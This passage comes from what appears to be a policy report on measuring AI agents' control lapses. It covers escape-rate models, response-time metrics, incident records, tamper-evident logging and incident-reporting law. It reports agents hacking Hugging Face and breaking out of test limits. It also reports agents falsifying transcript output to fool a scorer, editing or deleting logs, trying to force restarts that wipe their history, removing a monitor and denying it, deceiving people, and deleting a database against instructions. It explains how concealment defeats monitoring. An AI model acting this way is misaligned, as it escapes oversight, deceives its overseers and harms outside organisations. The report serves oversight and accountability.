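The rate also depends on the test conditions. AISI had misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't succeed within the permitted scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. The 8 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what customers' agents do. But AISI stresses that some agents in the test behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

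AISI's one-hour response time does not include the three days between the start of the unsanctioned behaviour on 25 July and the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring, which flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The alert led staff to one run, and they reached the total of ten by reviewing the full set. AISI is now checking earlier tests for similar behaviour, so the public figures may rise.

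### Why a rate per run is not a risk per attempt

A rate per run also depends on how long the agents are allowed to keep trying. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models a run as a series of attempts. At each attempt, the agent may complete the task, stop safely, act outside its limits with real effect (an escape), or carry on. If the chances of the three endings are *s*, *g* and *e*, and *h* is their sum, the probability of an escape within *K* attempts is

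*F*(*K*) = (*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*].

The bracketed term is the probability that the run has ended in some way by attempt *K*, and *e* / *h* is the share of endings that are escapes. The formula assumes the chances stay constant during the run.

Two quite different agents can have the same rate at one limit:

| | Chance of escape per attempt | Chance of finishing or stopping safely per attempt | Runs with an escape, limit of 10 attempts | Runs with an escape, limit of 100 attempts |
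|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 1% | 9% | 43% |
| Agent B | 3% | 29% | 9% | 9% |

Agent B is three times as likely as Agent A to escape on any given attempt, but it usually finishes or stops after a few attempts, while Agent A keeps going. The two would look equally safe in a test limited to ten attempts, but their results would be very different if a deployer then let them work all day.

An agent that uses up its ten attempts is another censored case, because it might have escaped on the eleventh. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that 79 did not distinguish running out of attempts from failing the task. None published everything needed to estimate the model in full. His classifications are rough, since a second reader agreed with the first only half the time on what counted as an attempt. Much of that disagreement arose where papers used turns, tool calls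 and whole runs interchangeably, which partly supports his complaint.

He also divides the chance of escape into the chance that an agent tries to leave its limits and the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In one study he cites, agents using a particular model attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent. An organisation that logged only the successes would miss half of the runs with an attempt, and its recorded rate could double after a change in permissions, even if the model stayed the same.

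The mix of tasks also matters. OpenAI reported that 93 per cent of the tasks its agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved, and the rest came from the other 700. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Some of that difference may be due to longer runs, because agents don't finish impossible tasks. Either way, a developer could lower its rate by testing on easier problems.

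A low escape rate is less reassuring when there are many runs. If one run in a thousand ends in an escape and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in a thousand runs is 63 per cent. Runs aren't independent when agents share what they find, as OpenAI's did in July, and Bouke treats the effect of sharing as an open question for experiments.

### Does a fast response show readiness for worse?

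A developer that has handled several lapses quickly may offer this as evidence that it could handle a much more serious one. The argument needs four premises:

1. The recorded times are accurate, and the recorded lapses are a fair sample of all that occurred.
2. The responses were fast because of monitoring, people and procedures that the developer still has.
3. A worse lapse would set off the same monitoring, and the same procedures would stop it.
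4. A response of the same speed would come early enough to prevent most of the harm.

The conclusion follows if all four are true, and they aren't absurd. A quick response shows that somebody was on duty, had the authority to stop a run and knew how. If a developer needs a day to stop a simple lapse, that is strong evidence that it isn't ready for a complicated one. A fast response is weaker evidence that it is ready, because simple lapses don't test everything that a bad one would. Verica also found no relationship between the duration and severity of outages in the VOID's reports, so outage data give little reason to infer severity from duration. An agent that is still acting could be different, because more time lets it do more.

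If AI agents hide some lapses, the recorded ones are the clumsy ones, which we would expect staff to catch quickly. Bouke distinguishes two effects of concealment. It makes a monitor that can stop a run less likely to do so, which allows more escapes. If the monitor only records, the behaviour stays the same but the recorded rate is too low. In both cases, detection times for the recorded lapses may look excellent.

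Concealment can leave traces of its own. When someone publicly challenged the agent in AISI's test, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but its use of an anonymity network had set off the alert. We can't conclude much about concealment in general from this case, because nobody would report a successful attempt. Drills in which the stand-in agent hides its tracks would be better evidence, though they would test only the hiding methods the organiser could think of.

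A good record with last year's models may not carry over to this year's more capable ones. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A more capable agent could find routes the monitoring doesn't cover, or do more damage in the same amount of time.

Developers can reply that their response improves too, and that a faster model doesn't change who has the authority to shut it down. They could also repeat their drills with each new model and apply the results only to that model and the access it had. These answers work well for gradual change, but they help little if a new ability first appears during a real lapse, as happened at AISI with attempts to deceive real people, which it had never seen from an agent before.

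De Vesine and Luck say that companies use incident metrics to reward employees, and warn that mean time to recover and raw incident counts create perverse incentives when incidents are rare. Arnott adds that employees may hold back problems that would hurt their metrics, or misreport data when bonuses or promotions depend on them. She writes for a company that sells incident-management software and cites no cases, but the temptation is easy to see. Without lying outright, a team could shorten its detection time by recording a later start, its containment time by closing the case early, and both averages by never looking through old logs.

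The usual reply is that people can manipulate any measure, and that a slow response would be easier to hide without one. So the developer could keep the figure but have someone outside the response team decide the onset and closing times, and reward staff for finding old lapses even when this worsens the average. Nash would rather look at near misses, at how many people and teams it took to handle an incident, and at whether anyone reads the reports afterwards. Those are harder to turn into a target, though people would soon stop reporting near misses if managers punished those involved. In drills, the organiser sets the onset, so the response team can't move it, but drills lose much of their value if the team hears about them beforehand.

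## The records developers and deployers would have to keep

Outsiders need the underlying records to check a published response time. For the July attack, the public has times for many machine events but few for the moments when people at OpenAI understood something or made a decision. OpenAI may have some of the missing times, but others are probably lost because nobody wrote them down at the time.

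### What each measure needs

To date the *onset*, developers and deployers need a written statement of the agent's limits and a log of its actions. The statement should have a date and version number so that nobody can adjust the limits after seeing what the agent did. Each log entry should give the time, the agent, the command or tool, the destination and the result.

Logs don't always record when each action happened. The transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told them that it couldn't feasibly reconstruct these within its time and computing constraints. Many runs lasted for days, so the start and end times give little information about when an agent first broke a limit. Recording the time of each action as it happens takes only a few bytes of storage per action.

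Measuring *recognition* requires an alert log and a decision log. The alert log records when each alert went out, who opened it and when. The decision log records what that person concluded, and must include decisions to do nothing. OpenAI says on-call staff advised on 27 June that the hacking test did not need to be stopped, but its report gives neither the time nor the reason. A decision log entry from that day could have settled whether OpenAI took about one day or about nine to recognise the takeover of its package server.

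The entry can be short. Responders could choose between "within limits", "outside limits" and "unclear", and add a time by which someone will look again. The time of the first "outside limits" entry then shows when responders recognized the loss of control, so nobody has to work out afterwards what a colleague was thinking. Responders could still choose "unclear" to put off a difficult decision, but a run of "unclear" entries with no follow-up would at least be visible.

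*Containment* needs an inventory of everything the system could still act through, including running copies, saved versions of the model, credentials, accounts and files left behind. OpenAI's inventory for July would have been long. In the first hours of 20 July alone, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed the 22 administrator accounts. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down a running checkpoint, which suggests that it had no complete list of the model's running copies.

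Each item in the inventory needs the time at which someone shut it off and checked that this had worked. If those times are *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, containment happened at

*t*(containment) = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ).

One missing time therefore leaves the whole figure unknown, however quickly the team dealt with everything else.

Measuring *blast radius* requires access logs from every system the agent touched, and these must record reads as well as changes. Many systems log only changes by default, which would leave copied data out of the count. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that even if no bulk copying appeared in the logs Hugging Face reviewed, data could still have left the environment. Anyone who reports a count of zero should therefore state which logs they checked and the dates those logs cover.

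All these records have to outlast the longest plausible detection time. Anthropic found its January lapse in August, by which time a company that deletes logs after 90 days would have lost the relevant ones. Victims need to keep their logs even longer, since they can't start looking until someone tells them. A year seems a reasonable minimum, though I base this on only a handful of cases.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists time to contain among the metrics that researchers can compute from agents' traces. Researchers can't compute containment time as defined here from traces alone, because traces show what an agent did but not when a person recognised the lapse.

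### A model incident record

The record proposed here has 15 fields. The table fills them in for the second episode of the July case, using the accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face and the outside investigators' report. All times are UTC. "Incomplete" means that the public record is incomplete; OpenAI presumably knows more than it has published.

| Field | Entry for the second episode | Status |
|---|---|---|
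| 1. Lapse, and any related lapses | Lapse beginning 8 July; relapse after the repair of 6 July | Firm |
| 2. Systems involved | In the Hugging Face attack, an internal research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%); another internal model on 19 July | Estimated |
| 3. Limits in force | Solve each task only through its intended weakness; no internet access. Full permissions not published | Incomplete |
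| 4. Onset, and the rule used | 8 July, 00:06; first successful unauthorised internet access | Firm |
| 5. First signal | 19 July, 12:03, monitoring alert; or by 17 July, Hugging Face's post | Disputed |
| 6. Recognition | 19 July, between 12:03 and 17:37 | Estimated |
| 7. Decisions, including decisions not to act | Nothing published between the alert and the first stop; no names or reasons | Incomplete |
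| 8. First stopping action | 19 July, 17:37, responders begin stopping runs | Firm |
| 9. Containment complete | 20 July at the earliest; no date for the replacement of all stolen keys | Incomplete |
| 10. Attribution | 20 July, by comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Firm |
| 11. Notification of those affected | Hugging Face, 20 July; dates for others not published | Incomplete |
| 12. Blast radius (list of counts attached) | At least three outside organisations; 41 Hugging Face workers; 956 secrets read at OpenAI; several counts missing | Incomplete |
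| 13. Reachable scope | At Hugging Face, about 54 clusters listed and 181 devices within reach; OpenAI's side not published | Incomplete |
| 14. Recovery | Rebuild began soon after the alert; end not published | Incomplete |
| 15. Records held, and their gaps | Copy of the message board to 19 July; about 1,300 transcripts for 7 to 13 July, some with lost or falsified entries | Incomplete |

Only four of the 15 entries are firm, although this is the best-documented lapse so far. The incomplete entries on decisions and on the end of containment matter most for judging the response. A developer could fill in both without revealing anything about how its models work.

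The status column matters because early entries will be wrong. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the tentative wording of Hugging Face's first notice as the right level of certainty for that date. Whoever updates a record should keep the old entry and date the new one. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a company acted slowly or didn't have the facts yet.

Fifteen fields may be too many for a minor lapse. If a coding agent edits one forbidden file and stops when told to, the record doesn't need an entry on reachable scope. The limits, the onset, the recognition and containment times, and the blast radius would be enough.

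### Who holds which part

OpenAI had trained the models it was running in July, so it held both the developer's and the deployer's records. When a company uses someone else's model, the developer and the deployer each hold part of the evidence.

| Party | What it holds | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model version, training history, the model's written reasoning, alerts from its own monitors | What the customer permitted and what the action did to the customer's business |
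| Deployer | Instructions, permissions, tool calls, approvals, business effects such as orders or deleted rows | Reasoning that the developer keeps private; similar lapses at other customers |
| Affected third party | Its own access logs, the credentials used, the data read or changed | Whose system it was and what its instructions were |

Replit's logs could show when its agent deleted the database, but the deletion counts as a lapse in control only because Jason Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. In its own records, the developer of the underlying model might have seen an ordinary database command.

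The division also affects which measures each party can calculate. A deployer with good tool logs can usually date the onset and containment without the developer's help. It may need the model's reasoning to find out whether the agent misread an instruction or ignored it, but the answer doesn't change the timing. A third party can measure little beyond its own exposure. Contracts could help by stating how long the developer keeps reasoning traces and how quickly it must release them after a suspected lapse.

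### Shared identifiers and clocks

After an incident, someone has to connect the records held by different organizations. OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to do this in July because the same stolen credentials, server address and outside account appeared in both investigations. The agents happened to leave these traces, and more careful agents might have left nothing that the two companies could match.

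A more dependable method is to give every run its own identifier and credential, and to put the identifier in each entry about that run. Before July, many of OpenAI's research runs logged in to the package server with a shared credential. A server log of those visits can show that some agent uploaded a file, but the login alone doesn't show which agent.

Requests to outside websites could also carry the identifier, as a random code with an address for reporting problems. The website's operators would then know whom to contact without learning anything about the test. A gateway outside the agent's control would have to attach the code, because an agent could leave it out or copy another agent's. An agent that bypasses the gateway would still send no code, as happened in July. The scheme would help most with agents that misuse a permitted route, such as the one that searched Hugging Face with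 a stranger's login token in May.

The agents had trouble with identifiers. Anyone could post to their message board under any name, and on 13 July one agent found that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents with public keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. These signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who the holder is. Log entries have the same weakness unless the developer issues the keys and records which run received each one.

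Logs can be joined by time only if their clocks agree. Machines normally correct their clocks against a common time source, and every log should use UTC or give its time zone. Otherwise even the date of an event can be unclear, as it was with the Medicare breach, which happened on either 18 or 19 June. At the height of the Hugging Face attack, the company's logs recorded an action about every 11 seconds, so a clock that is wrong by just a minute can move an entry past five others. An organisation can't always fix another company's clock, but it can measure the difference and note it in the record.

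Synchronised clocks don't resolve every conflict between records. The two companies' times for the first command on the agents' outside base differ by four and a half hours, which is far too much for ordinary clock drift, and resolving the difference would require the log entries themselves.

### Can the logs be trusted?

Everything so far depends on the logs being accurate. In July, agents tried hard to falsify them, and the two main reports seem to differ on how far they succeeded.

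Wijk and colleagues report that agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7 per cent, contain output that an agent deliberately falsified. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed a word and then waited but instead returned a different word at once. The researchers can't rule out subtler cases.

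The investigators separately looked for agents that had rewritten earlier entries, and found none that succeeded between 7 and 13 July. Agents did edit or delete some logs inside their own working environments, but the investigators say in their summary that the transcripts came from a separate mechanism, not from these logs.

OpenAI agrees that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs. But it says that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

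The two accounts can both be true. OpenAI's claim concerns the logs that reach graders and monitors, which may not be the same as the transcripts it gave the investigators. Or OpenAI may mean that its logging system recorded exactly what the tool returned, even though an agent had tampered with the tool. Neither report says which logs the claim covers.

The claim also offers limited reassurance, since the tampering may have failed to fool graders and monitors partly because few of them were checking. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI's scorer for this test didn't read transcripts, so falsified ones couldn't have misled it. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning also didn't yet focus on research runs.

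At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but they wanted to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read them. Agents only rarely and weakly reasoned about deceiving people. Still, a false entry misleads a human investigator even if the agent didn't intend it to.

The usual protection against later editing is an *append-only log*, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. It should be kept on a separate machine, and the credentials for that machine should not be stored on any system the agent can reach. This second condition is easy to overlook. On 19 July, agents read keys belonging to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

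An append-only log can also make tampering visible by chaining its entries. The software calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ),

where *r*ₙ is the *n*th entry, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint, and *H* is a function whose result changes unpredictably if any part of the input changes. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person with full control of the log could recalculate every fingerprint from 500 onwards, so the organisation should regularly send the latest one to an outside party. If it does so every ten minutes, an intruder can secretly rewrite at most the last ten minutes, which at the peak rate seen at Hugging Face would be about 55 actions.

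Chaining protects false entries as well as true ones, so it can't reveal that an agent falsified a command's output before it reached the log. To catch this, the organisation needs a second record from somewhere the agent doesn't control, such as the network gateway or the server that received the request. If the transcript shows a harmless test but the gateway recorded a connection to an outside company in the same second, somebody should investigate.

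Entries can also go missing. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its environment had crashed and restarted. The investigators estimate that 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the message board is missing. Some agents understood that a restart would wipe their recent history and tried to cause one, apparently without success.

Numbering the entries would reveal many such gaps. A *heartbeat*, a short message sent at regular intervals, would too, because the missing messages show when the record stopped. One of the agents built a heartbeat on the message board to find out when restarts were happening.

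### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice to look at more data.

The extra visits changed the findings considerably. The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and OpenAI later calculated that they held only about 30 per cent of the relevant agent activity. The final set came from a search for every agent that had interacted with the main message board. To test its coverage, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They concluded that the set covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

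They discovered the falsified outputs only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If the work had ended after two days, the published report would have relied on a small, unrepresentative sample and overstated how trustworthy its transcripts were.

The most serious restriction was the period the analysis covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but it also ended six days before OpenAI's alert. The agreement also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. The analysts could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but couldn't check how long OpenAI took to notice or stop them.

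Critics have called the team too small and its remit too narrow. Some also object to describing the work as independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and decides whether the same people get access next time. The investigators anticipated part of this, so they took no payment except free use of an OpenAI model for the analysis, and secured the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so. They state that it hadn't. The objection about future access is harder to answer, because investigators who expect to need another invitation have a reason to soften their criticism. Nothing in the report suggests that they did, but readers can't check what they left out.

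A more practical worry is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and that it made errors they didn't catch for some time. They saw no sign that it lied, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

People alone couldn't have done the work in six days, because the board copy contained about 1.2 million relevant entries and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). A model from another developer could have reread a sample to show where the two models disagreed. This wouldn't have removed errors common to both, but it would have reduced the dependence on a model that had taken part.

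### METR's proposal

Before its staff went to OpenAI, METR had set out what a fuller investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outside researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. The investigations would cover what happened and how training produced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early ones could give the public basic facts sooner.

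| What METR asks for | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that drove the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
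| Retraining without selected data, to test its influence | Outside the agreed scope |

The research model was unavailable because OpenAI had locked it away as part of its response. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. This is sensible containment, but it prevents anyone from reproducing the behaviour to understand it. Keeping one sealed copy that investigators can run on an isolated machine would allow them to study the behaviour while keeping the model contained, though after July a developer might reasonably doubt that the isolation would hold.

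The proposed logging would probably improve response metrics more than the deep investigations would. The Decoder reports that METR's own *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Most lapses will never justify weeks of outside work, but a short record of each one would still give researchers enough cases to compare if companies used the same fields and wrote down how they decided when a lapse began.

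The proposal, as reported, focuses on the agents' motives and training. Its questions cover which safeguards were active, but not when staff saw the first alert or why they let a run continue. METR should add those two questions to its list. Answering them requires the alert and decision logs.

### What the records would cost

Privacy is the most difficult problem that record-keeping creates for deployers. An agent's log can contain customers' messages, medical details or anything else the agent read while working. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, guidance for organisations that use AI, acknowledges that logs detailed enough for an investigation may conflict with systems designed to keep as little personal data as possible. It recommends settling this conflict before an incident and writing down how long each kind of data is kept.

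One compromise is to keep the outline of each action (its time, agent, tool, destination and result) for a year and the full content for perhaps three months, and to stop all deletion as soon as someone suspects a lapse. The outline would be enough to date most onsets, but often not enough to establish that an action was a lapse, because that can depend on what the agent read and wrote. The content would be gone in a case discovered after seven months, as Anthropic's was. An organisation that chooses this compromise should accept that it won't be able to explain some old lapses.

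Storing records is expensive for the largest developers, but reading them costs more. OpenAI's search of its old tests covers around 50 petabytes. Storing that data would cost about $1 million a month at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, while the search reportedly costs over $500,000 a day. The outside investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing on their 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or about $300 per transcript. Both costs are small for a deployer with a few agents. A company could also spend less on reading if it properly recorded each lapse when it occurred, because nobody would have to search everything later.

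Trade secrets are a real concern for some of these records but a convenient excuse for withholding others. OpenAI removed details from the investigators' report about how it had trained the research model and how often the agents' environments restarted. Competitors could perhaps learn something from those details, but they would learn very little from when an engineer opened an alert. A developer could publish the 15 fields and let investigators see the transcripts and training details under a confidentiality agreement.

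Legal liability may be the strongest reason not to keep good records. A decision log that shows staff recognising a lapse and letting it continue would help anyone suing the company. Lawyers may therefore advise employees to write less, and employees may choose to do so on their own. OpenAI states that outside counsel took part in its response and that experts including CrowdStrike were retained to assist counsel. Companies often arrange investigations this way after a breach, which can let them argue that a court shouldn't order the release of the experts' findings. OpenAI hasn't said whether it would make that argument.

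Separating facts from judgements about fault would remove some of the risk. An entry such as "Run left active at 14:10, next check at 15:00" describes a decision without admitting that it was wrong. Keeping no log also carries a risk, because the company then can't show that its staff acted reasonably on what they knew. Still, a company that expects its records to hurt it more often than they help will probably put little in the decision log unless a law requires more or protects what employees write there.

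## How far reporting law and voluntary commitments supply these records

The EU, California and New York have laws on reporting serious AI incidents, but these laws are mainly meant to warn authorities of severe harm. Most of the control lapses described so far caused no such harm. Even when a lapse qualifies for reporting, the developer doesn't have to state when anyone noticed it or when the system could no longer act.

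### Triggers, deadlines and clocks

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Following the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

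The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires a signatory's first report to cover seven items: the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. A root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as data on near misses, can follow. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then file a final version within 60 days.

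The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 73 requires providers of these systems to report serious incidents to national authorities.

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

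- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

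The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but sets a shorter deadline. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts | Dates required |
|---|---|---|---|
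| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | Start and end, or best approximations |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | None listed in the article |
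| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | One date |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | One date |

### Would the July attack have to be reported?

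The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these triggers because it was serious but injured nobody.

Under the EU Code, a signatory would probably have to report the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. The Code lists cyberattacks explicitly and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. A company could object that the Code gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and that the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. But the five-day deadline would have little purpose if cyberattacks counted only when they also caused one of those harms. The main model was unreleased, but this makes little difference because the Code covers development as well as sale, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already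 on the market.

Article 73 would not apply. The agents were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI and were not a high-risk product on the EU market.

In California, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI rules out three of the law's four categories, which depend on death, injury or catastrophic damage. It thinks the attack might meet parts of the fourth, deception, but is much less sure that this would be enough to require a report.

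The doubt is reasonable because the agents falsified command output mostly to fool an automatic scorer, and a test scorer may not count as "controls or monitoring". The developer could also dispute whether a hacking test was designed to elicit this behaviour. Even if it lost both arguments, someone would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The lapse of 6 October, in which a programming agent removed its monitor and later denied it, comes closer to this category, although it affected no outside company. It looks like deception to subvert monitoring, and it happened outside a test. The only point left to dispute would be whether it increased catastrophic risk.

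New York's definitions are the same as California's, so the July attack would probably not be reportable there either. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, but it applies only to incidents that must be reported.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have kept an earlier, broader bill that the governor vetoed, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed that developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

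That wording would cover the July attack and the break-in at the Medicare portal. It would probably not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own package server, their 17,000 posts on a German wiki or the removal of a monitor in October, because none of these exposed another organisation's secrets. The proposal is also about monitoring, so unless the state widened the reporting trigger too, a developer could detect such conduct without having to tell the authorities.

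The trigger for reporting could be broader. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with those that did. Nearly every lapse in this report would meet that definition, but so would many harmless mistakes. The authority would have to sort through them, and companies might start filing brief reports with very little useful information. A compromise would be to require full reports only for severe cases and a few standard dates for the rest.

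### Why a deadline is not a response time

Each of these deadlines limits the time between a developer becoming aware of an incident and reporting it. Detection time has ended, or nearly ended, when that period begins, so a developer can meet the deadline however poor its monitoring is.

California's reporting deadline runs from the date of discovery, so meeting it does not show that a company detected a lapse quickly. Anthropic found its January lapse in August. If the law had covered that lapse, a report filed two weeks after discovery would have been on time, even though detection took at least six months. A company that noticed a lapse within ten minutes but filed on the sixteenth day would have broken the law.

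A deadline can nevertheless help an authority estimate detection time, provided the report gives the right start date. Let *S* be the start date, *R* the date of the report and *L* the time limit. If the company filed on time, it became aware of the lapse no earlier than *R* − *L* and no later than *R*, so

*R* − *S* − *L* ≤ time to awareness ≤ *R* − *S*.

If OpenAI had filed an EU report on 25 July and given 8 July as the start date, the authority could have worked out that OpenAI took 12 to 17 days to become aware of its model's involvement. The actual figure was 12 days. With a 72-hour limit, the range would have been three days wide rather than five. Short deadlines therefore make this estimate more precise, regardless of how urgently the authority needs the warning.

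The estimate depends on which kind of awareness starts the reporting period. Under the EU Code, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its own model was involved, which this report calls attribution. In July, attribution came only a day after recognition, but the gap could be months if a victim knows about an attack long before anyone traces it.

California and New York ask for "the date" of the incident, but a lapse that goes on for days has no single date. For the July attack, the developer could enter 8 July, when its agents got online, 11 July, when they entered Hugging Face's systems, or 19 July, when the developer noticed. Entering 19 July would make detection look instantaneous.

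The EU's end date is also ambiguous, because the European Commission chapter doesn't define the end of an incident. For the July attack, it could be 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out, or 29 July, when OpenAI stopped the last known checkpoint. Exposure time would be about 5 days using the first date and 21 using the second. The chapter does define "resolved", but that comes later than containment, because it requires corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to reduce the risk.

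A clock that starts at awareness may also encourage a company to put off concluding that an incident has occurred. New York limits this by starting the clock when the developer knows enough for a reasonable belief, even if nobody has formally declared an incident. If an event like the port sweep of 27 June fell under New York's law, OpenAI would have to explain why the facts its responders had that day didn't already support a reasonable belief. California's SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so the dispute there would be about what that word means. Courts might read the two laws similarly, but New York's wording gives a developer less room to wait.

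None of these provisions requires the developer to warn the affected organisation. A developer could report to the authority within 72 hours and still leave that organisation uninformed for weeks, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Other laws, such as those on personal data breaches, may require notice, but many lapses expose no personal data.

### Logging and retention

The quality of a report depends on the logs behind it. Of the three jurisdictions, only the EU directly regulates operational logs in its AI law. Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the authorities.

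These articles require less than they seem to. Article 12 requires logs to show when each use began and ended only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. For other systems, the log has to support monitoring and help identify risks, so it can omit details such as who opened an alert. Research agents and ordinary coding assistants usually aren't high-risk systems. Keeping logs for six months is also too short for the slowest cases, since Anthropic's January lapse could have lasted longer.

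The duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Signatories to the EU Code must keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. The Code also calls for companies to track relevant information before they learn of an incident, because it may otherwise be lost or overwritten. But the five-year rule doesn't clearly cover a raw log that nobody yet connects with an incident. A company could delete such a log after three months and discover the incident in the fourth, too late to keep the log.

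The Code also states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, compares this with the EU's approach to data breaches, where a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. The firm adds that it isn't yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. If it does, it should ease the fear of liability that discourages companies from keeping a decision log.

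### What reaches the public

California and New York exempt these reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in January 2027 and January 2028 respectively. If California keeps applying its threshold as it did in July, its first annual publication may draw on very few reports.

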